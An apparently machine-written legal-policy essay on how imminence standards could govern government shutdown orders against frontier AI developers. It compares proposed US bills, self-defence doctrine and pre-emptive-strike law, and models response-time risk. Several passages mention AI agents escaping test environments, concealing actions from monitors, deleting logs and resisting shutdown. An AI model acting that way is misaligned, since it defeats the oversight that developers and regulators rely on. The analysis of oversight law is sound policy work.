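Florida has made a narrower request. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in June and later asked for an injunction, arguing that the company could not regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The proposed order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause might make an injunction seem unnecessary, as the change in de-icing practice did in Denver, but OpenAI has also said it intends to resume. Eight other states sued the company in October, seeking penalties and a ban on developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that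 the models share human values.

Bot Mutiny also mentions a suit over the opposite complaint, in which the plaintiffs accuse four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

### What the cases required

In the cases that plaintiffs won, experts could usually explain how the harm would reach people. For example, microbes turn mercury into methylmercury, fish absorb it and people eat the fish. *Reserve Mining* had the weakest evidence of this kind, but even there doctors knew that the fibres were dangerous in the lungs. The fictional developer's figures establish only the first step, that research has become faster. The developer's critics would have to rely on argument and other companies' incidents to explain how faster research would lead to a loss of control, and how that would lead to a catastrophe.

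The harmful process had also begun in these cases. The fictional developer's position is weak on this point if a court counts the automation of research as part of that process. Under the broad language in *Dague*, the company is already at a point in a chain of events that may end in harm. The developer would answer that a catastrophe would depend on decisions it has not yet made, whereas mercury stays in a river whatever the polluter decides next. A court that followed *Meghrig* would look for a threat that exists today. A finished model that had resisted shutdown in tests would be stronger evidence of one than a graph of research speed.

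Courts then required either near certainty or a remedy that was modest compared with the risk. A 20% chance of catastrophe is far from "certain and inevitable" and falls short of the standard in *Winter*. It would also fail the Illinois definition, because the chance of catastrophe before the end of a nine-month hearing would be only 10%, and it would not exceed 20% however long the hearing took.

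For a milder order, 20% is very high. When the Supreme Court reviewed a workplace limit on benzene in 1980, four justices suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might well be a significant risk. The fictional estimate is 200 times higher and concerns far more people. A judge with authority under an endangerment statute could reasonably order the developer to pay for independent tests, preserve its records and give notice before the next training run. The waste Act does not give a judge that authority, though, because a training run is not solid waste.

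If the evaluator's estimate rose to 90%, the plaintiffs could probably show that irreparable harm was likely, and a shutdown order would be much easier to defend. The lack of a definite date would matter less than it did under *Brandenburg*.

### Whether AI is too uncertain for the comparison

One objection is that scientists understand pollution and climate change far better than AI takeoff, the runaway acceleration that recursive self-improvement might cause. Toxicologists can expose fish to contaminated water and count the survivors. Climate scientists have more than a century of temperature records and a well-tested account of how carbon dioxide traps heat. Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so there is no record to check the evaluator's 20% against. On this view, the figure is one person's judgement, and a court should treat it as the kind of speculation that the trial judge in Maine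 excluded.

The best reply is in *Ethyl*, where the D.C. Circuit recognised that evidence about new hazards is often uncertain or conflicting because it lies at the frontier of scientific knowledge. Requiring strict proof of cause and effect would protect people least from the dangers that are hardest to study. Later evidence supported the EPA's decision about lead. The average level in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, while refiners were reducing the lead in petrol. *Reserve Mining* is a weaker example, because early studies of cancer in Duluth found no clear effect from the water.

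This reply works better for an agency than for a judge hearing a private lawsuit. The EPA had a mandate from Congress and its own scientists, and it had published its reasoning for outsiders to criticise. It also knew that lead was a poison, and the dispute was about how much harm small doses caused. AI researchers still disagree about whether acceleration leads to a loss of control at all, so *Ethyl* cannot settle how well AI trends predict danger. An agency with similar powers over AI could use the trend to justify safety tests or a slower schedule, much as the EPA gave refiners several years to reduce lead instead of closing their refineries.

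## The view that only imminent danger should allow an AI shutdown

One view is that the state should be allowed to shut down an AI developer only when catastrophic harm is about to happen, and that ordinary regulation should handle more distant dangers. This view is based on the idea that evidence can justify a safety test without justifying closing a company.

### Why wait for an emergency

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Kevin Frazier (2026) warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers "before any actual emergency occurs". Four days later, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) objected to lawmakers' proposals for AI "kill switches" because it remains dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut down,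 and when using them would be justified.

If a statute leaves the last of these questions open, the official who wants to act also gets to define the emergency. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin think many American emergency powers already work this way. They call such powers "near-blank checks" for the executive in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). They are writing about emergency law in general, but Trump declared trade deficits an emergency in 2025 after they had lasted for decades, and an AI trend would be much easier to present as new and alarming.

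Officials may also feel pressure to act early. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. An official who lets a dangerous model run will take the blame, while one who stops a harmless model can claim to have prevented a disaster because nobody can prove otherwise. Investors, customers and generals would push the other way, so officials would not necessarily act too soon. But an imminence test would at least make them describe a particular harm and say when they expect it.

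The export controls of June 2026 are the best evidence for this argument, because the Commerce Department took two models offline without having to find that any harm was near. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein concluded that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for when to use it. Some supporters of stricter regulation make the same complaint. The Institute for Law & AI argued that, even if the decision was right, the government had improvised with laws not designed for frontier AI and had given Anthropic no due process. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

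A shutdown also hurts people who have done nothing dangerous. The June order cut off every user of Fable, but the model had been public for less than a week, so few businesses can have depended on it. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do more damage. TechTarget already advises companies to consider the possibility of such interventions when negotiating contracts with AI vendors. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that the switch itself would cause a disaster. A more modest version of that worry is reasonable, since a mechanism that can turn off a widely used system at once would be a valuable target for an attacker.

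Harm to users is a good reason to be careful about taking released models offline, but a much weaker reason to let a training run continue, because nobody depends on the unfinished model yet. Trend-based warnings mostly concern training and internal research, so the concern about users applies least to the shutdown orders those warnings are meant to support.

The department relied on export law in June, so a stricter definition of "emergency" would not have stopped it. To provide the protection Frazier wants, Congress would have to prohibit any shutdown that fails the imminence test, whichever law the government relies on.

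### California's two-speed reporting rule

Later drafters took much of their vocabulary from California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

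This definition has no time limit, so a material risk of a disaster in ten years could qualify. Imminence affects only how quickly a developer must report. The developer normally has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

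SB 53 gives nobody the power to shut down a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk can be loose because the definition mostly triggers paperwork. A bill that used the same definition for a shutdown power would need a further condition, and most of the proposals in Congress add one about timing.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The draft kept California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If this list is complete, the bill would not let the government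 block a model that helped somebody build a nuclear weapon, although California's definition covers that case.

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order and prove its case there, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the developers' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

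This design resolves most of Klaassen and Frazier's questions, because a judge rules on a petition from one named department about a danger of a stated size and kind. It also prevents a repeat of June, when the department acted first and explained itself later. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the court stage need not be slow, but the department would need to have its evidence ready.

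Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes the company as saying the draft bill represents proposals it had already been advocating. The draft's trigger is quite different from the acceleration threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. If the company crossed that threshold, a regulator with only the powers in the draft could have no grounds for a petition.

### The proposals in Congress

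The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July, does not use an imminence test at all. The secretary of homeland security could act after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". An incident counts if a model does any of these things outside structured testing:

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
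- behaves in a way nobody intended and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its own safety restrictions

The secretary could then order any action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, from suspending a single account to shutting the model down. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. No reply from the secretary within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

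For mass casualties, requiring an event that has already happened is stricter than requiring an imminent one. But most of the listed incidents can happen without hurting anyone. A model that hid one action from its monitor could trigger the power even if no catastrophe was likely for years. The bill therefore meets Frazier's demand for a defined trigger better than his demand for an actual emergency.

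The bill's exclusion for testing could also cause disputes. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation. OpenAI could have argued that this was structured testing, and the government could have replied that an evaluation stops being controlled once the agents reach another company's servers. The bill does not clearly settle who would be right.

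The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose main sponsors are the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, has stricter procedures but defines imminence loosely. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's.

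The word "present" there describes the risk, not the harm, so a material chance of catastrophe in ten years is already a present risk, much as the mercury in the Penobscot River was. But on that reading, "imminent" would exclude almost nothing, because every real risk is present. Judges generally avoid interpretations that make a word in a statute pointless, so a court would probably require the harm to be nearer in time, though the bill contains no guidance on how near.

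The secretary could issue an order in two stages, starting with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip the notice if the danger seemed too close and would then have to explain why in writing. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, a phrase the bill does not define.

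A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding about the facts at that time. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary would have to withdraw an order once the risk had passed. Judges could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but until a final order was issued, they could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose a model for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the facts.

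For dangers that are not imminent, the FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private evaluators. They would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. This test is close to Learned Hand's formula, which also does not mention time. An evaluator who found the safeguards inadequate would recommend corrections, but would have to refer the failure to the secretary, within 72 hours, only if it also posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

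That division of labour is the best answer to the objection that an imminence test ignores slow-building danger. The test would apply only to the most drastic remedy, while evaluators examined everything else. The bill would also make developers report any loss of control, even if it hurt nobody. *Congress moves at tech pace* expects this to discourage developers from quietly patching a test environment each time a model escapes. It adds that the number of reports could also fall because a model had learned to attempt escape only when nobody was watching.

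Like Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act tries to rule out other ways to restrict a model. Nobody in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under the Act's procedure. But officials could argue that this ban did not apply if they relied on a less urgent danger, so the clause might even encourage them to describe a danger as distant. They could make the same argument if they relied on another purpose, such as keeping technology from foreign armies, which is the kind of reason the Commerce Department gave in June.

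Two other proposals are less developed. On 19 November 2026, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a bipartisan SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", along with civil penalties. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block the release of certain models judged unsafe, which a company could challenge in federal court. The word "unsafe" does not require imminent danger, but the senators had not published a text and were still debating how much power to give the government.

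| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What must be shown | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer | Developer reports what it discovers | Report within 24 hours; no shutdown power | In force |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk | Federal court | Commerce Department proves its case | Block on release or use | Company promised a revision in October 2026 |
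| AI Kill Switch Act | "covered incident has occurred" | Homeland security secretary | A determination, with no stated standard of proof | Proportionate action, up to shutdown | Introduced July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | "present or impending catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | Preliminary determination, then written finding; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Suspension or restriction for 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Introduced July 2026; in House committee |
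| SAFE AI Act | "serious and immediate danger" | Federal government | Bill text to follow | Emergency power to stop a model | Outline released November 2026 |

A strict trigger is different from a strict standard of proof. A court can be quite sure that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe without thinking that catastrophe is likely. None of the published wording sets a minimum probability, so a judge or secretary would have to decide whether 20% was enough and how soon the harm must be expected.

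### What the critics of Anthropic's draft objected to

AI safety advocates reacted angrily to the leaked draft. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry". According to Stanciuc, Shakeel Hashim argued in the publication Transformer that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because evaluators could certify themselves, with no standards or licensing, and because the government would find it much harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

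Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part of the bill on preempting state laws, describing its wording there as "not precise enough". The rewrite addresses one complaint, but not Bullock's about auditors or Hashim's about blocking a model.

The objection about auditors would be just as serious under any other trigger. An evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill may miss a danger whether it is ten years or a week away. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to provide the evaluations at first and to approve any private evaluators who take over later. Congress could adopt that idea and still require imminence for a shutdown.

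The proposals also differ on state law. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want to let states adopt stronger protections, while Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would override some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53 and laws in New York and Illinois as targets of the FRONTIER Act. California would probably lose its 24-hour reporting rule under either Anthropic's draft or the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws that do not single out AI developers. These probably include the California governor's emergency powers, so the state would lose early warnings but could still act in an emergency.

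Hashim complains that Anthropic's draft makes a model much harder to block. Only part of his complaint can be about the word "imminent", because the bill he prefers uses the same word. The larger differences are that Anthropic's draft has a shorter list of causes and requires persuading a judge before anything stops. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first, and the developer would have to comply while it disputed the decision. Someone who thinks imminence is the right test could still prefer to let the secretary act first, particularly if a model was already escaping.

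The objection to the word "imminent" itself is that it is not as clear as its supporters want. Courts have used it for an attack seconds away and for cancer twenty years away. If Congress does not choose between those meanings, officials will, which is what worried Klaassen and Frazier. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Before making a final finding, officials must apply any methods the secretary has published for judging such risks, so developers could know in advance how the department would measure the danger. But the bill does not require the secretary to publish any, and a provisional order could go ahead without them.

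Supporters of the strict view could reduce the doubt further by setting a specific time limit. A statute might, for example, allow a shutdown only if there is a substantial chance of catastrophe within 90 days unless the government acts. Everyone would then know roughly what officials had to prove. The rule would also exclude most trend-based warnings until very late, and it is unclear whether that would leave enough time to carry out a shutdown.

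### The fictional developer under each trigger

Suppose the fictional developer, with its 20% chance of eventual catastrophe, is large enough for all these proposals to cover it.

Under SB 53, the risk is foreseeable because the evaluator has foreseen it, and 20% is surely material. It counts as catastrophic if the evaluator expects the harm to come from a listed cause, such as a model evading control. The developer would have to explain how it assesses and reduces such risks, but it would not have to file the 24-hour report because no incident has occurred.

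A petition under Anthropic's draft would probably fail. The feared harm is large enough and could come from a listed cause, but few judges would call a 2% chance within three months imminent. The department would also have to say which model it wanted to block, because these proposals authorise orders against particular models. A trend-based warning concerns a whole series of models. The evaluator may think today's model is safe and that the danger lies in the one it will help to build, or in the one after that.

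The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply either, because it requires an actual incident, and even a forecast that put the chance of one at 90% would not meet that requirement. If one of the developer's research agents, working outside a test, deleted a log to hide a mistake from its monitor, the secretary could act the same day. However, the Act covers companies that offer their technology to others, so the developer could argue that an agent it used only in-house was exempt.

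Under the FRONTIER Act, the result depends on what "present" means. If the risk only has to exist now, the secretary could act on the evaluator's 20%. If the harm has to be near, the developer would win for the same reason as under Anthropic's draft. The bill allows restrictions on particular uses, so a cautious secretary might try a narrow order. She could stop the company from using its best model for AI research without restricting customers' access, which would interrupt the trend with little disruption for people who depend on the model.

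Even that order might not cover every successor model. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. A successor that the restricted model designed, but that the company trained on other data, might not qualify. Recursive self-improvement could take that form. The secretary could add the successor to the order by name, but only after learning that it existed.

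The orders are also too short for this kind of risk. To cover the 27 months in which nine-tenths of the risk falls, the secretary would need a 45-day provisional order, a 90-day final order and at least eight renewals, each with a new finding that the danger was imminent. After a year without a disaster, it would be hard to keep making that finding. The orders better suit a model caught helping somebody make a virus, because a few months might be enough to fix its safeguards.

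The phrase "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI outline would probably exclude the fictional case too. The danger in that case is serious, but "immediate" usually means closer in time than "imminent". However, the Dutch Supreme Court read "immediate" more loosely in the climate case.

If the evaluator's estimate rose to 90% with the same timing, the chance of catastrophe would be 9% within three months and 45% within nine. A judge might well call that imminent and grant the department's petition. Under a 90-day rule, the outcome would depend on whether 9% counted as substantial.

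## The view that imminent should mean the last chance to act

A law that allows a shutdown only when catastrophe is less than 90 days away is of little use to a government that needs four months to stop a training run. The last-chance reading avoids this problem by treating a threat as imminent when the government has reached its last effective opportunity to prevent it, even if the harm is still months away. It rests on the idea that imminence is only a proxy for necessity, so necessity should decide when the two conflict.

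### State v. Norman and the case for dropping imminence

In *State v. Norman* (1989), the Supreme Court of North Carolina considered the case of a woman who had shot her husband while he slept. He had beaten and burned her for years, doused her with hot coffee, forced her into prostitution at a truck stop and threatened to kill her. When the police came, she did not file a complaint because she feared he would retaliate. He kept beating her, refused her food and made her sleep on the floor. In the middle of the night she took a grandchild to a neighbour's house, came back with a pistol and shot him three times in the head.

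The trial judge did not let the jury consider self-defence, and the state supreme court agreed. An expert had testified that Norman thought her death at her husband's hands was inevitable, but the court said this did not establish a fear of imminent death and that she had "ample time and opportunity" to find other ways to prevent further abuse.

Allhoff points out that if Norman had other ways to protect herself, the court could have rejected her claim because the killing was unnecessary, without mentioning imminence. If she had none, the court was in effect telling her to wait until her husband woke up. Allhoff finds this the hardest of the cases he discusses and is not sure that Norman should have lost. She was physically able to leave the house, but after years of abuse she may have felt that she could not escape the marriage. Courts in California and some other states still require a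 battered woman to prove imminence, but they have made this easier by letting juries consider her experience when they decide whether her fear was reasonable.

Allhoff would drop the imminence requirement. He observes that American law already separates imminence from necessity, because every state except Vermont lets people fight an attacker in their own home even if they could safely flee. He also thinks necessity explains the cases that defendants lost for lack of imminence. Schroeder, the Nebraska prisoner who stabbed his sleeping cellmate, could have reported that night's threat to the warden. The prison had apparently ignored his earlier request for a transfer, but Allhoff thinks he should have asked again. If Schroeder could have proved that asking was useless, perhaps he should have won.

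Allhoff knows of no real case in which force was clearly necessary against a harm that was not imminent, so he uses hypothetical ones. In one, Albert is locked in a cell with a pistol and a single bullet, and Bertha is about to fetch twenty friends to attack him. One bullet will not stop them all, but if he shoots her now, they will never come. Allhoff thinks Albert is permitted to shoot her, however long the friends would take to arrive, because he will have no later chance to save himself.

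He concedes that there is a practical argument for keeping the requirement. Cases like Albert's are rare, people are too ready to believe that force is necessary, and an imminence test restrains them. But he does not think this argument justifies making someone wait for certain death.

Steinhoff had already criticised arguments of this kind in 2015, because they usually assume that force is necessary only if it is the mildest means that would work. Suppose a victim will almost certainly survive if she shoots her attacker, but has only a 99% chance if she uses a taser. Steinhoff would let her shoot. If the law required the taser, one innocent person would die for every hundred such attacks, and he sees no reason why victims should bear that risk for their attackers' benefit.

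For more distant threats, he accepts a separate justification from German law, which he translates as "justifying defensive emergency". It requires a stricter proportion between the harm done and the harm avoided. If the force is lethal or extremely harmful, the person it is used against may fight back, whereas an attacker may not fight back against justified self-defence.

Steinhoff's distinction suits shutdown orders well. A government that acted early would have authority to intervene, but less freedom in how it did so. It might have to bar a developer from using its best model for AI research rather than close the company, even if the narrower order was slightly less certain to work. The developer would keep a right to resist, which in a country with functioning courts means a right to contest the order promptly.

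### Windows of opportunity between states

Governments adopted the last-chance reading mainly to deal with terrorism. Terrorists do not mass troops on a border, so a government may learn that they are planning an attack without learning when or where. In 2012 the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem published sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups, after discussions with state representatives who had operational experience. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, quotes the eighth, which lists several things to consider when deciding whether an attack is imminent:

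- how immediate the threat is, and what kind of threat it is
- how probable an attack is
- whether the attack would continue a pattern of armed activity
- how much harm it would do
- whether the state will have other opportunities to defend itself effectively with less harm to bystanders

The last item expresses the last-chance reading. The principle does not specify how much weight each consideration carries, or whether a very grave attack can count as imminent when it is improbable, but senior lawyers for the American, British and Australian governments adopted the principle in speeches in 2016 and 2017. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of the law on cyber warfare, contains a similar test, which is whether a state that failed to act now would be unable to defend itself once the attack began.

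The US Justice Department had already stretched the concept of imminence in a white paper of November 2011. Some weeks earlier, an American drone strike in Yemen had killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom the government considered a terrorist. The paper set out when the government could lawfully kill a citizen abroad who was a senior al-Qaeda leader. The leader had to pose an imminent threat, but officials did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. The department reasoned that al-Qaeda's leaders were continually planning attacks, so officials had to consider "the relevant window of opportunity", the possibility of sparing civilians and the likelihood of preventing later disasters.

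Allhoff objects to this use of the word, although he would often accept the result. He argues that whether a window of opportunity is closing affects whether force is necessary, but has nothing to do with whether an attack is imminent. He thinks governments hold on to the word because of its status in international law. In his example, recruits at a terrorist training camp will not attack for years, but the camp disbands tomorrow and a drone could destroy it tonight. If nothing else could ever stop the recruits, Allhoff would permit the strike without calling the danger imminent.

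O'Meara concludes that imminence in this broad sense is a proxy for necessity in international law, which is almost what Allhoff concluded about criminal law. But O'Meara would let a state use its last chance to stop an attack only if it has positively identified the attack, though some details may be missing. The state may not use force against a danger that might never take shape, however terrible. Most trend-based warnings about AI would fail this condition because they do not identify a particular model that will do a particular kind of harm.

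It is also unclear which event the last chance is meant to prevent. Lubell (2014) raises this question about nuclear programmes in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*. A government might mean its last chance to stop the enemy from acquiring a bomb, to stop preparations for a specific attack, or simply to bomb the facility while that would still work. Each answer gives a different date. The last chance to prevent a training run likewise comes well before the last chance to prevent the release of the finished model.

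Lubell accepts that an early strike could in theory be necessary but doubts that anyone could show this in practice. Only a few things can still stop an attack that is hours away, but one that is three years away depends on so many later events that nobody can credibly claim to know that only force can prevent it. Lubell therefore hesitates to apply the Danube case, in which the International Court of Justice said that a distant peril might be imminent. That case concerned environmental damage, which scientists could study, rather than another government's future intentions.

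No government can be certain of an attack that has not happened, so Lubell asks how sure it needs to be. The more evidence it requires, the more often it will fail to stop a real attack, but requiring less means it will more often attack people who were not going to attack. A government that normally required 95% certainty might settle for 80% if the attack would be nuclear, because wrongly waiting would do so much harm. Lubell allows this only for a specific attack, not for general fear of a hostile country. The evaluator's 20% in the fictional AI case is far below both figures.

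### Letting AI make the forecast

If the trouble with early action is poor foresight, better forecasting might help. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard propose the law should let an AI system authorise action against threats that are not imminent. Suppose in 2021 the system predicts an attack in 2029. Force in 2021 would not normally be a last resort, because eight years leave time for diplomacy and other measures. Grimal and Pollard would have the system apply the last-resort test to the situation in 2029. If it has calculated every possible move and found no other way to prevent the attack, the state may act in 2021.

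Grimal and Pollard require the system to verify that the threat is real and would amount to a grave use of force. It may target only military objectives, must keep civilian harm in proportion and must consider how people would rebuild afterwards. They mainly have in mind influence campaigns, including messages meant to provoke others into using force against the adversary. They ask whether the system should also be able to order a direct attack, but do not try to settle the question.

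Grimal and Pollard's argument assumes that the system has calculated everything. They compare it to a chess engine, but admit that a chessboard has 64 squares and restricted moves, while the number of variables in the world may be infinite. They also concede that, with the technology of 2022, it was "utterly defensible" to doubt that a machine could ever predict every outcome with complete accuracy. In the 1980s, a Soviet warning system called Oko falsely reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles, and the officer in charge correctly trusted his instinct instead. Grimal and Pollard reply that people should not judge future technology by past failures.

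AI has become much more capable since Grimal and Pollard wrote, but even an excellent forecaster cannot always give a definite answer. If the outcome depends on decisions that managers and governments have not yet made, the best forecast might still be a 20% chance of catastrophe. That would not show that every milder measure would fail. They also expect people to rely on predictions without knowing how the system reached them, which would make it very hard for a judge to review the decision. In a case against a frontier developer, the forecasting model might come from the developer or from a competitor that would profit from the shutdown.

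### The rule and the arithmetic

The last-chance reading can be written as a simple rule. If T is the time until the danger arrives and R is the response time, the state should act when

expected T ≤ R

A government that needs four months to stop a danger nine months away can wait five months, but if it waits six, the danger will arrive before it can be stopped. The last-chance rule works well when everyone knows the date the danger will arrive.

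In the fictional case, nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If the trend leads to catastrophe, the median time to danger is 9 months, with an 80% range of 3 to 27 months. The "expected" time could mean either the median or the average, which is about 13 months because a few very long delays pull it up. A government that needs four months to respond could wait five months if it used the median and nine if it used the average. Either way, it would run a large risk of acting too late.

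To measure that risk, one has to assume a shape for the distribution. A lognormal distribution fits these figures, because 9 is three times 3, and 27 is three times 9. In such a distribution, the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve. The chance of danger within four months is then calculated as follows:

1. On the logarithmic scale, the distance from 9 to 27 is ln 3, or 1.099. A tenth of a bell curve lies more than 1.282 standard deviations above the middle, so one standard deviation is 1.099 / 1.282 = 0.857.
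2. The distance from 9 down to 4 is ln(9/4), or 0.811. Dividing by 0.857 gives 0.946 standard deviations.
3. About 17% of a bell curve lies more than 0.946 standard deviations below the middle. This is the chance of danger within four months if the trend leads to catastrophe.
4. The chance that the trend leads to catastrophe is 20%, so the overall chance is 0.20 × 17%, or about 3.4%.

For a response time of one month, the distance is ln 9, or 2.197, which is 2.56 standard deviations. About 0.5% of the curve lies below that point, and multiplying by 20% gives 0.1%. Other response times give these results:

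| Response time | Chance of danger within it, if the trend leads to catastrophe | Overall chance | Increase in overall chance after a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.7 points |
| 2 months | 4% | 0.8% | 1.2 points |
| 4 months | 17% | 3.4% | 1.5 points |
| 6 months | 32% | 6.4% | 1.3 points |
| 9 months | 50% | 10% | 1.0 points |
| 12 months | 63% | 13% | 0.7 points |

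If a response takes four months, an order issued today has a 3.4% chance of already being too late. If the government waits another month, that chance rises to about 4.9%. The chance of acting in time shrinks gradually, so there is no single last moment to act.

A more useful rule would limit this risk. A legislature might, for example, require action before the chance of being too late exceeds 1%. In the fictional case, a government that needs more than about two months to respond would have to act now, while one that needs only a month could wait. The legislature would still have to justify the 1% by weighing how bad the catastrophe would be against the cost of a shutdown, much as in Hand's formula.

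The calculation also gives governments a reason to prepare. A government that cut its response time from four months to one would reduce the chance of being too late from 3.4% to 0.1% without stopping any research. Even if the chance that the trend leads to catastrophe rose to 90%, that government's risk would be only about 0.5%. But if the response takes a year, an order issued today would come too late in 63% of the cases that end in catastrophe, so it would achieve much less.

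The one-month figure is the least reliable because it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. The 80% range puts a tenth of the cases below three months but does not show how they are spread within that period. If they were spread evenly, 3.3% of all cases would fall in the first month instead of 0.5%, and the overall chance would be 0.7% instead of 0.1%.

### Whether everyone can claim the last chance

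The main objection to the last-chance reading is that anyone who wants to act early can claim to have no later opportunity. Israel made this claim about the Osirak reactor. O'Meara also describes a worry that terrorism has become "permanently imminent", because when a group is always plotting, any day could be a government's last chance to act. A steady AI trend could likewise let officials renew a shutdown order indefinitely.

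A government can also make its last chance to act come earlier through its own neglect. If it trains no inspectors and prepares no legal procedure, it will need longer to respond and can claim that it has to act sooner. A statute could prevent this by not counting any delay that the government could reasonably have avoided. Under international law, governments that helped to cause the situation already cannot plead necessity.

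The reaction to Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor suggests that governments can still reject a false claim. The United States said its only reason for finding that Israel had violated the UN Charter was that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. O'Meara agrees that peaceful means were available and concludes that Israel's claim fails even on a broad reading of imminence. But this judgment came after Israel had destroyed the reactor, so a workable rule needs limits that apply before a strike.

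One proposed limit is to require specific evidence. Bethlehem would require a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent, meaning credible information that supports the conclusion with a high degree of confidence. Past attacks by the same group make that basis easier to establish because they prove intention and capability. The fictional developer has no record of attacks. A stronger case against it would identify the next training run and explain why the resulting model would be harder to control than the last one.

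Another limit is to require the government to try milder means first, unless they would clearly fail. This takes time. If officials spend two months on inspections before starting a four-month shutdown process, the total is six months, and the chance of being too late rises from 3.4% to 6.4%. They could avoid most of this increase by preparing the shutdown order during the inspections.

Independent review is the hardest limit to apply between states, because it normally happens after force has been used and much of the evidence is secret. In 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen, in Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron cited "clear evidence" that Khan was planning attacks on Britain, but the government did not publish it. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, President Trump said that Soleimani had been targeting four American embassies,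 but his defence secretary said he had seen no evidence of this. O'Meara wants governments to justify such strikes to the Security Council, but acknowledges that a successful strike also removes some of the evidence, because the attack it prevented never took place.

Courts could review an AI shutdown much more effectively than a drone strike, which no court can reverse. A judge can examine secret evidence in private before a shutdown order takes effect, and can lift the order if later tests show that the danger was exaggerated. This makes the last-chance reading safer for shutdown orders than for war, but the hearing lengthens the response time. If it adds a month to a four-month process, the chance of acting too late rises to 4.9%, unless the judge suspends the training run until the hearing is over.

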